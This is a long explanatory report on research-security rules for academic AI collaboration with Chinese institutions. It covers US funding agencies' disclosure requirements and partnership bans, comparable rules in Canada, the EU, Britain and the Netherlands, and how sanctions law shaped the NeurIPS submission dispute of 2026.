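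A written scope of work, which can fit on one page, should name the project, the supervisor, the data and the systems, and state whether the visitor may log in from abroad or do work for the home employer. It should also require the visitor to list all funders and affiliations on papers. The host must word it carefully, because a clause that stops the visitor from publishing could make the project lose its fundamental research exclusion. If the work changes, the supervisor should update the document before granting new access.

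None of this limits what colleagues explain to the visitor over lunch or in the weekly group meeting, including about other people's projects. If the group wouldn't want the visitor's employer to have that know-how, it should offer a different project or decline the visit.

On the last day of the visit, the host should close the visitor's account, cancel access keys, change any shared passwords, and remove the visitor from code repositories, shared drives and chat groups. The supervisor and the visitor should agree in writing which code and data the visitor may take home. Many visitors continue on the project afterwards as remote collaborators. They then need a new, smaller set of permissions, and the host should ask again who employs them.

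## Meeting US funding agencies' rules on foreign ties

A project that needs no export licence can still lose its federal grant over a foreign tie, because an agency may refuse to fund research even when it is legal. Until recently, American agencies mostly asked applicants to disclose such ties and then judged the risk. In 2026 the Pentagon banned some partnerships on projects it funds, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, proposed a similar ban.

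### What applicants disclose and certify

The disclosure rules go back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which the first Trump administration issued in January 2021. Researchers who apply for federal money must tell the agency about their foreign positions and any foreign support for their work. At NSF they list positions in a biographical sketch and support on a separate form. An AI professor who spends each summer at a laboratory in Shenzhen would list that post in the biographical sketch. If the laboratory also lets her use its computing cluster, she would list that access as support, even though no money changes hands.

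Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, anyone taking part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" can't hold a senior role on an NSF project, and the Pentagon can't fund a project that includes such a person. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, reprints the definition in its guidance for reviewers. The programme must offer something of value in return for an objectionable commitment, such as handing over unpublished results, recruiting other researchers or signing a contract that is nearly impossible to leave. It must also have a sponsor in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a connection to a Pentagon list. A paid summer post at a Chinese university meets this definition if the contract requires the professor to hide it from NSF, but a lecture in Beijing doesn't meet it just because a Chinese university paid for it.

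Lead investigators on recent NSF awards must certify every year that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*. NSF told universities that from 2 December 2025, everyone in a senior role on a new proposal must also certify that they have completed research-security training. Universities have their own duties, including reporting foreign money and not hosting a Confucius Institute, a Chinese state-funded centre for language and culture.

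### One proposal at several agencies

Pentagon reviewers apply a table of criteria called the decision matrix to proposals that the department has already selected for a likely award. They check the past five years of the lead investigators, and of anyone else the university names as essential, for talent programmes, foreign funding, patents filed abroad and ties to organisations on 13 government lists. These include the Entity List, the Pentagon's own lists and the Treasury's SDN list, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may not deal at all. The 2025 version used only four lists but covered ten years, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026).

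Suppose an American professor wants to study how a team of robots can plan together when radio contact is poor. Since 2023 she has written three papers with a colleague at Beihang University, which is on the Entity List.

If her proposal includes the Beihang colleague as a partner, the matrix prohibits the award. If she leaves him out, the reviewers must still ask for measures to reduce the risk, but under the matrix the pair's earlier co-authorship "should not be a basis for rejection". The programme chooses the measures, which in her case might include a yearly report on her foreign co-authors or a promise not to publish with Beihang while the grant runs.

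Reviewers use the lists as they stand on the day of the review, so an old paper can become a risk if a university linked to it was added to a list last month. The ban also covers equipment from listed organisations. Michigan State University (2026) tells its researchers that this applies to the individual project, so a researcher could keep a listed company's robot in the laboratory for other work. The Pentagon's matrix doesn't define "equipment", so a group that builds on an open-weight model from a listed company should ask the Pentagon whether the model counts.

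NSF has so far decided such cases individually, under a framework called TRUST. On 8 July 2026, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* announced that reducing the risk was no longer enough where a listed organisation was involved. The agency planned a ban modelled on the Pentagon's, with some differences.

| The professor's tie to Beihang | Pentagon matrix | NSF's July 2026 plan |
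|---|---|---|
| Her colleague works on the funded project | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| They wrote papers together in the past five years | Allowed with conditions | Not covered |
| They keep working together using other money | Allowed with conditions | Allowed as worded, but NSF has not defined "collaboration" |
| She holds an unpaid visiting post there | Allowed with conditions | Not allowed during the award |

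The lack of a definition of "collaboration" matters most for papers. The University of Kentucky warned its researchers that NSF seemed to be reading the term broadly and that co-authorship might count. The professor and her university would both have to certify that they comply. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) points out that a false certification, even if only reckless, can lead to penalties under the False Claims Act. A cautious university may therefore tell her to stop working with the Beihang colleague altogether, although the plan doesn't require it.

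NSF intended the ban to start in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, but it was still a proposal on 4 December. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that NSF had by then dropped some of its most controversial ideas for changing its grants. Research organisations still warned that the restrictions could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

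The Energy Department also has a research-security office that reviews applications case by case. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, said in July that the department was taking "some positive steps" but still had gaps to close. The professor should expect the department to ask about Beihang, and should get a decision on her colleague before she builds a proposal around him. At NASA his university's name would hardly matter, because since 2011 a law called the Wolf Amendment has barred the agency from cooperating bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it and the FBI certifies it.

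The White House budget office's proposed grant rule would extend a similar approach to every agency. Grant recipients could not use federal money for a collaboration with a "covered foreign country or entity", according to *Proposed OMB Rules Would Have Wide-Ranging Effects on Federal Grantmaking*, a summary by NAICU, an association of private colleges. Under NSF's plan, the professor could replace her Beihang colleague with someone at Tsinghua, which is not on the lists, but the budget office's rule would bar her from using federal money to work with either.

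### The House report on Pentagon-funded papers

The Pentagon tightened its rules after the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Fox in the Henhouse* in September 2025. The committee's investigators searched a commercial database, Dimensions, for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had a Chinese partner. They found about 1,400, involving over 300 grants. They then looked into the Chinese institutions and authors, mainly in Chinese-language sources, and found that just over half of the papers had a partner in China's "defense research and industrial base". That category includes military bodies, arms companies and defence laboratories. It also includes whole universities that the defence-industry agency SASTIND helps run, so a paper can count even if its Chinese author works in a civilian department.

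Other sources give different totals. *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), an Associated Press story in The Independent, reports some 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) gives a higher count of about 2,400 papers. Neither source explains the difference. The $2.5 billion works out at about $1.8 million per paper, so it is almost certainly the full value of the grants rather than what the Pentagon spent on the joint work.

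The report's executive summary lists AI as one of the sensitive fields, with hypersonics, quantum sensing and others, but doesn't give the number of AI papers. One of the committee's examples is a 2025 paper by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University, written with colleagues at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It concerned Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics for choosing a series of actions when each outcome is uncertain. Reinforcement learning is based on the same mathematics. The paper acknowledged a Navy grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems", as well as Army and NASA funding.

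The committee considers the military use of this work clear, but Markov decision processes can help run a warehouse as well as plan a drone swarm's mission, and textbooks have taught them for decades. The grant's title describes what the Navy wanted from its American researchers, not what the paper contains. A reviewer would worry more that people paid to work on drone swarms were in regular contact with a university that builds drones for the Chinese military. Someone would have to read their correspondence and shared files to find out whether anything useful passed between them.

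An acknowledgement is also weak evidence of transfer because scientists usually thank every grant that supported any of the authors, and a Pentagon grant may have paid only for an American student's time. The acknowledgement doesn't show that money or unpublished results went to China, or that the Pentagon knew about the partner. The committee also notes that the Pentagon awarded many of the grants before June 2023. The Associated Press reported that federal law did not prohibit research collaboration with the listed organisations, although Congress had by then begun to restrict Pentagon funding for some of it.

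The committee's most striking case involved a doctoral student rather than a joint paper. Ruopeng Liu, who is Chinese, worked in a Duke University laboratory that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves in 2006 with Air Force money. He encouraged a collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, which Duke's professors approved, and allegedly transferred the Duke laboratory's proprietary research to China. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of related materials for stealth. If the allegation is right, Duke lost far more through Liu, who worked in the laboratory every day, than it could have lost through its published papers. Yet the 2026 matrix doesn't count being a student somewhere as an affiliation, and reviewers examine students on the American team only if the university names them as essential to the project.

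### New rules, audits and bills

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, responded in a memo of 9 December 2025. He ordered damage assessments of selected cases from the committee's reports, to start within 45 days, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *ICYMI* (2026). The memo also barred awards to companies on the 1260H list, introduced yearly spot checks on a sample of awards, and set up a shared store of risk reviews. Before that, one part of the department could assess a professor without knowing that another part had already done so.

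The damage assessments could be the most useful of these measures because they could show what a Chinese partner learned, which counting papers can't do. But the results announced since then concern ended partnerships. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, to audit their foreign collaborations and report by the end of the month to stay eligible for research money. Physics World noted that the Pentagon hadn't explained why it chose these 30, and that the administration had criticised prominent universities over unrelated issues. Newsroom America described the 80 or so endings announced in October as "termination-related actions", so some may have been steps towards ending a tie. The number also doesn't show how many partnerships were dangerous, because a university that risks losing all its Pentagon funding has good reason to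 end harmless ones too.

In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had safeguards against foreign influence but had not assessed whether they could apply them without discrimination, according to Legis1, a political news service. *Fox in the Henhouse* argues that Beijing is the one singling out people of Chinese heritage, by pressing them to help, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that agencies apply their safeguards fairly. The Pentagon's lists name organisations, which leaves less room for bias than a judgement about a person, but officials still choose the conditions for each researcher. An agency could check for bias by comparing the conditions it sets for researchers of different backgrounds who have the same ties.

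On 10 March Moolenaar wrote to NSF about universities receiving its SECURE grants, which fund improvements in research security and require recipients to strengthen their screening. FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026) reports his allegation that University of Washington researchers had published on AI and other subjects with scientists in the Chinese military. He also alleged that Texas A&M had worked with the military's National University of Defense Technology on reconnaissance and imaging. Moolenaar argued that the universities may have broken their grant terms and export rules, but a list of joint papers isn't enough to show whether they did.

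FDD also describes the committee's January allegation that the same military university had standing access to NSF's supercomputing networks. The news site Nextgov/FCW later obtained screenshots of the access portal that supported the allegation. Such an account could be more useful than a co-authored paper to a group that trains AI models. A university can fix the problem quickly by checking who holds accounts on its machines.

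At a hearing on 15 July, Moolenaar said his committee had found about 4,350 Energy Department-funded papers involving Chinese organisations, more than half of them with defence ties. Rebecca Keiser of NSF told lawmakers that universities would be responsible for enforcing her agency's planned ban, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

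Moolenaar's first attempt to put such bans into law was the SAFE Research Act, which Congress left out of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. It would have gone much further than the Pentagon's rules by denying federal science funding to researchers who collaborated with risky organisations controlled by foreign adversaries, and Pentagon funding to universities that partnered with such organisations. AIP reported that two associations of research universities wrote to Congress that the bill's "enormously broad definitions" would in practice force every university to end its work with many foreign institutions or give up federal money.

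The defence acts that did pass are narrower. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the act for fiscal year 2025 barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with institutions on the section 1286 list and required it to check awards periodically. Section 215 of the 2026 act continues the ban but lets a senior Pentagon official waive it for an individual grant in the interest of national security. By mid-October 2026, the bill for fiscal year 2027 had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

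In May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, a successor to the SAFE Research Act. It would restrict what researchers may do with money from any federal agency, but wouldn't punish them for work funded by other sources. It still defines collaboration broadly, to include co-authorship, data sharing, visiting scholars and joint supervision of students, according to Choate's *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026). In October, Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

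Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who organised a protest letter against Moolenaar's earlier legislation, thinks the NSF ban and the budget office's rule would only harm American science. Kevin Wozniak of the university association COGR objects more narrowly that signing the same paper doesn't necessarily mean two people collaborated. 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an article in Science, reports both objections. Wozniak's point is strongest for papers with dozens of authors, who may never have spoken to one another. Many AI papers have only a handful of authors, who more often know each other's work well.

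### Whether the rules work

Stoff and colleagues ask in the title of their February 2026 study whether American research-security policies are working. The study is not fully independent of *Fox in the Henhouse*, because Jeff Stoff and LJ Eads, who co-wrote it, also supplied data and software for the committee's count. But the study counts only papers written with defence laboratories, so it excludes papers written with a civilian department at a SASTIND university.

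The study's 313 federally funded papers with such laboratories show that the ties continued after NSPM-33, but not how many researchers broke a rule. NSPM-33 mainly requires disclosure, and published papers don't reveal what someone wrote on a grant form. Many of the authors may have had nothing to disclose, because the forms cover positions and research support, and a Chinese co-author may provide neither. The study's papers also begin two years before NSPM-33 and end before the Pentagon's wider ban. A fair test of the ban would have to compare papers from grants awarded before and after it, and the later papers would take a few years to appear.

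The study is better evidence about which ties the rules can cover. The Pentagon's matrix covers some ties that the disclosure forms miss, because its reviewers look at co-authors. But it relies on lists that don't name most Chinese defence laboratories. If our robotics professor worked with someone from a defence laboratory at an unlisted university instead of her Beihang colleague, a reviewer who only searched the lists would find nothing. NSF's plan has the same weakness.

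Of the 1,793 papers that American institutions wrote with the defence laboratories, 1,480 acknowledged no federal money, so conditions on how researchers spend a grant would probably not have stopped them. The SAFE Research Act would have applied to many of these collaborations by making researchers choose between the partner and any federal funding. That is the best argument for the Act, but its definitions would also have covered a great deal of harmless work. A university can address the same collaborations with less damage by checking the partner's laboratory on every joint project, whoever pays for it.

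## How other governments control research partnerships

Canada and the European Union attach security conditions to research money, but they exclude different partners. Britain mostly advises universities and lets them choose their partners, within the limits of export and criminal law. The Netherlands wants to vet individual researchers. The same AI project can therefore be acceptable in one allied country and ineligible for funding in another.

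### Conditions on research money

Canada's federal funders refuse a university grant if the project aims to advance a technology on a list of sensitive research areas and someone working on it has a current tie to an institution on a second list. A tie can be a job, an appointment, research done there, or money, equipment or other support from the institution. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023) sets out this rule, which covers funding calls launched since 1 May 2024.

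The Government of Canada lists six AI fields as sensitive: AI chips, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, data science and digital twins (computer models that track a physical object using sensor data). Together they cover nearly all academic AI research. The policy doesn't cover research that only uses AI as a tool. According to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, for example, a social scientist who sorts data with AI is outside the policy, but that scientist must tell the funder if the work produces an advance in AI itself.

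The second list, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (January 2024), has 103 entries: 85 Chinese, 12 Iranian and 6 Russian. It includes all of the Seven Sons and some institutions better known for civilian computer science, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. It also gives aliases, including the civilian-sounding name that scientists from the military's Information Engineering University have used. Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University are not on the list, although both have defence laboratories.

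Applicants judge for themselves whether their research is sensitive. If it is, everyone with a named role signs a statement that they have no tie to a listed institution. Students don't normally sign, but they must follow the same rule. Funders check random samples of grants they have already awarded, and Public Safety Canada, the federal security department, coordinates the checks on the signed statements. A researcher who signs a false statement can lose the grant and future federal funding.

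Canada's rule allows a researcher with a disqualifying tie to take part once the tie has ended. A student who left Beihang last month can join a project immediately, unless she has a formal obligation to return. The Pentagon, by contrast, considers ties from the past five years. Canada's rule avoids excluding researchers whose only tie is an old one, but a professor could also resign from Beihang just before applying and keep all his contacts there.

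Canada has also answered the question about co-authors that NSF left open in its July plan. Writing a paper with someone at Beihang doesn't create a tie to Beihang, but including that co-author could break the policy if a sensitive federal grant supported the research. The exceptions are colleagues who stopped working on the project before moving to Beihang, and members of very large consortia who had no direct part in the funded work.

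Nobody outside government can yet tell how many grants this policy has stopped. In its *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies*, the Government of Canada promised the first results for late autumn 2025, but in July 2026 it still listed no annual report later than 2023–24. The University of Calgary alone reviewed 622 applications in the policy's first year, according to its *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*.

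An older Canadian scheme reviews research partnerships with companies case by case. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* explains that funders pass worrying applications to the department, which asks the intelligence agencies for an assessment. Funders refused 32 of 1,739 applications on security grounds between July 2021 and March 2023. The following year they referred 24 of 1,140 to the department and refused four.

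That decline could mean that applicants learned to manage the risks, or that they dropped risky partners before applying. The share of applicants who correctly identified their project's risks did rise, from 47% to 65%. But according to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update*, some researchers, especially those early in their careers, avoid foreign partners or student hires because they misunderstand the rules. Refusal figures don't include these lost collaborations.

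The European Union has limited power over its members' universities. In May 2024 its member governments adopted a Council recommendation that each country advise universities on research security and that funders build risk checks into grant applications. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't single out any country, so national rules still vary widely.

The EU can set much stricter rules for research it funds itself. The European Commission adopted the 2026–27 programme for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, on 11 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Horizon Europe*. AcademicJobs' *What the Horizon Europe Policy Shift Means for EU-China Research Ties*, a summary on a recruitment site, reports that the Seven Sons are barred from the whole programme. Other Chinese institutions can still join some projects in three areas: culture and society; climate, energy and transport;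 and food and the environment. AI projects usually belong to the digital and industrial area, which isn't one of the three.

An applicant should confirm this in the text of the call. The European Commission's *General Annexes* (2026), which contain the programme's standard conditions, don't cover calls from the European Innovation Council or the European Research Council, a major funder of individual scientists.

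The EU may later adopt binding rules. At the start of December 2026 the Commission proposed a European Research Area Act, which Mugur describes as the first EU regulation designed to deepen the single market for research (*Comisia Europeană propune Actul privind Spațiul European de Cercetare (ERA Act)*, 2026). A regulation applies directly in every member state, so any security duties in the final text would be binding, unlike the 2024 recommendation. Maassen and Palmowski expect the act to take a long time to become law (*The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, 2026).

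### Advice backed by law in Britain

British universities decide most cases themselves. The government's Trusted Research guidance sets out what they should check, and its Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) advises them on particular partnerships. By March 2026 RCAT had 19 staff, had worked with more than 155 institutions and had managed over 500 cases, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). AI was among the topics it advised on most, and export control was among the most common issues.

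The Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) usually starts a review because someone at a university is worried. It can therefore look at partners and topics that aren't on any list, but a university that notices nothing may never ask. RCAT can't forbid a project, but the government can refuse an export licence and, under the National Security and Investment Act, review deals that give a partner control of assets such as intellectual property. Helping a foreign intelligence service can also be a crime, as MI5 reminded universities in its alert. Foreign researchers who want to work in Britain may also need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS).

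It is hard to judge how well the advice works. In an older answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, the government said it had no plans to publish the outcomes of requests or the countries involved, because universities had to be able to trust the team. That is a fair reason to keep names secret, but a weaker one for not publishing how many projects went ahead, changed or stopped.

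### The Dutch plan to vet researchers

The Dutch government announced a bill in April 2025 that would require state screening of researchers and master's students before they work with sensitive knowledge (Government of the Netherlands, *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge*, 2025). Universities would have to report what sensitive knowledge they held (Cursor, *Netherlands at risk of becoming administrative country*). The plan covered 115 research fields, including generative AI (Dutch News, *Universities warn student screening will hurt their reputation*, 2025).

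The Dutch education ministry expected to check about 8,000 people a year, including Dutch nationals, according to Dutch News' *The Netherlands to screen academics to stop knowledge leaks* (2025). Delta, Delft University of Technology's newspaper, reports that the system would cost the government €15.3 million, plus €7.9 million to set up. If the first figure is annual, as it appears to be, each check would cost the state about €1,900, and universities would have their own costs.

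The universities' association called the plan unworkable and expensive. The Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, argues that screening large groups is too imprecise and conflicts with academic freedom. The objection about precision is strong, because false alarms are as much a problem here as in visa screening.

The Dutch government has not yet begun screening foreign students and researchers. Justis, the agency that would run the screening, can't start before 2028, and the minister also wants more time, according to Ad Valvas' *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away* (2026). The article describes a bill that covers only people from outside the EU, which makes it narrower than the 2025 plan. Meanwhile, universities do their own checks, which had led to hundreds of rejections by spring 2025.

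The Dutch national advice desk for knowledge security tells people not to report suspicious individuals by name, because of privacy rules. A further bill would let the desk handle personal data, according to Ad Valvas' *Knowledge Security Desk set to use personal data* (2026).

### One vision project under three systems

Suppose a computer vision group has an idea for detecting small objects in aerial photographs and wants to develop it with a professor at Beihang. The professor will stay in Beijing, and the partners will publish their paper and code.

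A group in Toronto can't use a federal grant to work on object detection with a professor from Beihang University. Canada gives object detection as an example of computer vision, the project would advance it, and Beihang is on Canada's list of Named Research Organizations. The group could drop the professor, or work with him on a separate project using other money, as long as he has no access to the grant-funded research.

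In Manchester, the university would probably ask RCAT for advice and check whether any file or piece of equipment needs an export licence. It could then refuse because of Beihang's defence work, or agree and limit what the partners share. Two British universities could reach different decisions on the same facts.

A group in Munich applying to Horizon Europe would have to leave Beihang out, if the recruitment site's summary is right. If it used German funding instead, it would have to follow the German funder's rules.

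The answers also depend on the partner and purpose. The Wuhan laboratory in the table is the one at Huazhong University of Science and Technology whose Chinese name includes "national defence".

| Project | Canadian federal grant | Britain | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detection method, with Beihang | Refused | University decides | Not eligible |
| New detection method, with the Wuhan defence laboratory | Allowed under this policy | University decides | Probably not eligible |
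| Counting crops with an existing detector, with Beihang | Policy doesn't apply | University decides | Not eligible |
| Counting crops with an existing detector, with a Chinese agricultural university | Policy doesn't apply | University decides | Possibly eligible |

Canada's policy does worst in the second row, where it allows a project on target-like objects with a defence laboratory in Wuhan because neither the laboratory nor its university is on the January 2024 list. Researchers are also supposed to be careful with unlisted partners, but the policy leaves this to their judgment. Horizon Europe's rules probably exclude the laboratory, but only through restrictions that also exclude many harmless Chinese groups from digital research. Britain's system could distinguish the laboratory from those groups if somebody at the British university looks up the laboratory's Chinese name.

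The Dutch bill covers people who work with sensitive knowledge in the Netherlands, so it would not cover any of the four projects if the Chinese partner stayed in China. It would apply if the professor came to Delft for a year to work with such knowledge.

### When a refused partner goes elsewhere

If the Beihang professor is refused in Toronto, he can write to a group in Manchester. The effect of the refusal depends on how rare the Toronto group's knowledge is. He may lose only a few months if ten groups in other countries know the method equally well, but he loses more if only the Toronto group knows how to make it work.

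Even strict rules leak when each country decides alone. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each group he approaches has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ groups accepts is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 41% for five groups and 65% for ten. Real refusals aren't independent, since many universities consult the same public lists, so the true chance of finding a partner is probably lower.

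There is little direct evidence that partners move in this way. China's share of Britain's international AI collaborations rose from 18% in 2018 to 24%, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China*, while joint work between China and the United States declined. This is consistent with diversion, but China's growing AI output could explain it just as well. Showing diversion would require following particular researchers or projects after a refusal, and neither Canada nor Britain publishes the records needed to do this.

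### Common rules or national discretion

A common list would make refusals harder to get around and simplify international projects, which now have to satisfy several lists. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026) advises Canadian researchers with NSF money to check American lists as well as their own country's. Some Canadian provinces have further rules that don't fully match the federal ones. For now, a team with money from several countries should check every funder's conditions before it agrees on who will do what.

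Sharing evidence could help governments even more than sharing a list. Canada's January 2024 list doesn't include the China General Technology Research Institute, the funder MI5 warned about in 2026. Governments that shared evidence could notice such a sponsor even if it backed only one project in each country. Canada already discusses research security with its G7 partners and with Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, but they mainly exchange practices and information about threats, and each government still decides for itself which partners to restrict.

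One argument for letting each country decide which universities to list is that it limits the harm from mistakes. If one country wrongly lists a university, the university's researchers can still work with groups elsewhere, and their foreign colleagues can show that the listing was a mistake. A common list would shut them out everywhere at once. Another argument is that a common list would require governments to list institutions based on another country's secret intelligence, and they might be unable to defend those listings in their own courts.

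Countries also want different things from China. The Koala News reported that Australian university leaders visited China in October 2025 with a programme focused on farming technology, the green transition, and care for the old and sick, which were priorities their prime minister had agreed with China's premier. A rule designed for American drone research would suit that programme poorly.

Allies also sometimes disagree about which of them to trust. In June 2026, groups of leading British and German universities urged the EU to keep its next research programme open to all "trusted partners", according to Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026).

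It seems worth having a short shared list of military universities and known defence laboratories, with a quick way to appeal, since few of these cases depend on national circumstances. The list should name individual laboratories like the one in Wuhan, which Canada's list misses. Adding whole civilian universities would again cause false alarms, in every country that used the list.

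## Publishing, peer review and conferences under sanctions law

Staff at a university that refuses to work with a Beihang laboratory may still meet the laboratory's researchers at a conference, because large AI conferences accept papers from almost anywhere. The rules on funding and visitors do not govern who may submit a paper, but sanctions law can, as the organisers of one of the largest conferences found in March 2026.

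### What a conference adds to the paper

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, received more than 21,500 papers in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Anyone can read the accepted papers online, so people travel to the conference to learn what the papers leave out. An author at a poster can explain which training runs failed and what fixed them.

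Reviewers usually see new results before other readers do. Authors submitted papers in May for the December 2026 conference, although many researchers post their work online before the reviews are finished.

Companies also go to conferences to hire. *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (AFP, in The Star, 2026) describes technology firms and investors scouting for talent at NeurIPS. A new employee brings far more tacit knowledge than anyone could share in a conversation between sessions, so conferences probably transfer the most AI capability through recruitment.

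### When reviewing a paper counts as a service

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, and its ban on dealing with anyone listed includes providing services to them. The ban also applies to American organisations abroad, so NeurIPS, whose foundation is in California, cannot avoid it by meeting in Sydney.

People have long disagreed about whether peer review is such a service. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using sanctions to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". The exemption clearly covers a finished paper, but OFAC has held that it doesn't cover unfinished work or substantive changes that an American makes to someone else's work. OFAC once applied this so strictly that an American editor needed a licence to reorder sentences or correct the grammar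 in a manuscript from an embargoed country. Representative Howard Berman, who wrote the amendment, replied that such editing was part of publishing and therefore exempt. He called OFAC's restrictions "patently absurd", according to Physics Today's *US government backs off from imposing restrictions on publishers*.

In April 2004, OFAC relented and accepted in a letter to a publisher that reviewers may point out errors, ask for more data or suggest a different analysis, because the author still decides what to change (OFAC, 2004). Copy-editing is also allowed. But an American who in effect becomes a co-author with someone in an embargoed country is providing a prohibited service. The exemption also doesn't cover export-controlled information, so a reviewer can't include a chip company's confidential process data in the comments.

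The letter mainly concerned authors in Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, though its conclusion also mentions authors "with whom transactions are otherwise prohibited", which could include people on the SDN list. OFAC replaced it with newer guidance in 2016, so an organiser shouldn't rely on it alone. No court has ruled directly on whether peer review is a prohibited service, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on an independent blog. The analysis also describes a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at certain public conferences, as long as there was no exchange of money or technical help. Most organisers would rather refuse a few papers than go to court over whether they can review them.

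The Entity List doesn't raise this problem, because a manuscript that its authors intend to publish is normally outside the EAR. An American can therefore review a paper from Beihang without a licence.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

On Monday 23 March, NeurIPS published its handbook for authors. The organisers wrote that American law prohibited them from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing "sanctioned institutions", and that they could not accept submissions from those institutions. They linked to OFAC's general search tool, which covers the SDN list and several lists with milder restrictions.

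One of those milder lists includes companies that the Treasury links to China's military-industrial complex, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Americans may not buy or sell these companies' publicly traded securities, but may review their papers. The list also includes the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

The handbook's meaning for universities was less clear. AFP counted Beihang and Harbin Institute of Technology among the sanctioned institutions, but they are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The handbook didn't define "sanctioned", so researchers at the two universities couldn't tell whether to submit.

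| Author's employer | What the listing restricts | Handbook of 23 March | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body on the SDN list | All dealings, including services | Refused | Refused |
| Huawei or SMIC | Trading in securities, under the Treasury's list | Refused | Accepted |
| Beihang | Items under the EAR | Unclear | Accepted |

On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The CCF also threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue of recommended conferences, the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily reported. Chinese universities use the catalogue in promotions and performance reviews, so the threat mattered even to researchers without strong views on sanctions.

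On Thursday, NeurIPS posted a vague reply on X that didn't include an apology. By then some researchers outside China were protesting too. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore announced that she wouldn't review for the conference, although the rule affected neither her nor her employer. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

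On Friday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) added penalties in its *Statement* (2026). It stopped funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stopped accepting papers from the conference as representative achievements in applications for CAST projects. A Chinese academic society could still evaluate and recognize a paper, which left a way around the second penalty.

NeurIPS reversed the policy soon afterwards, as Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required. The timing suggests the boycott at least hurried the reversal, but NeurIPS was also facing criticism from elsewhere, and the wider ban had no good legal basis.

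The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only SDNs and anyone the organisers reasonably believe represents or is affiliated with one. This is narrower than the original rule but still covers many Chinese entities, about 873 by Tang's count. The lists and agencies are easy to confuse. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly put Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list, and the corrected rule places OFAC in the State Department rather than the Treasury. An author whose employer appears in the Treasury's search tool should check which list the result comes from before giving up on a paper.

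### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large American publisher of journals, had made a similar mistake in 2019, when it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. The CCF protested then too, and the IEEE backed down.

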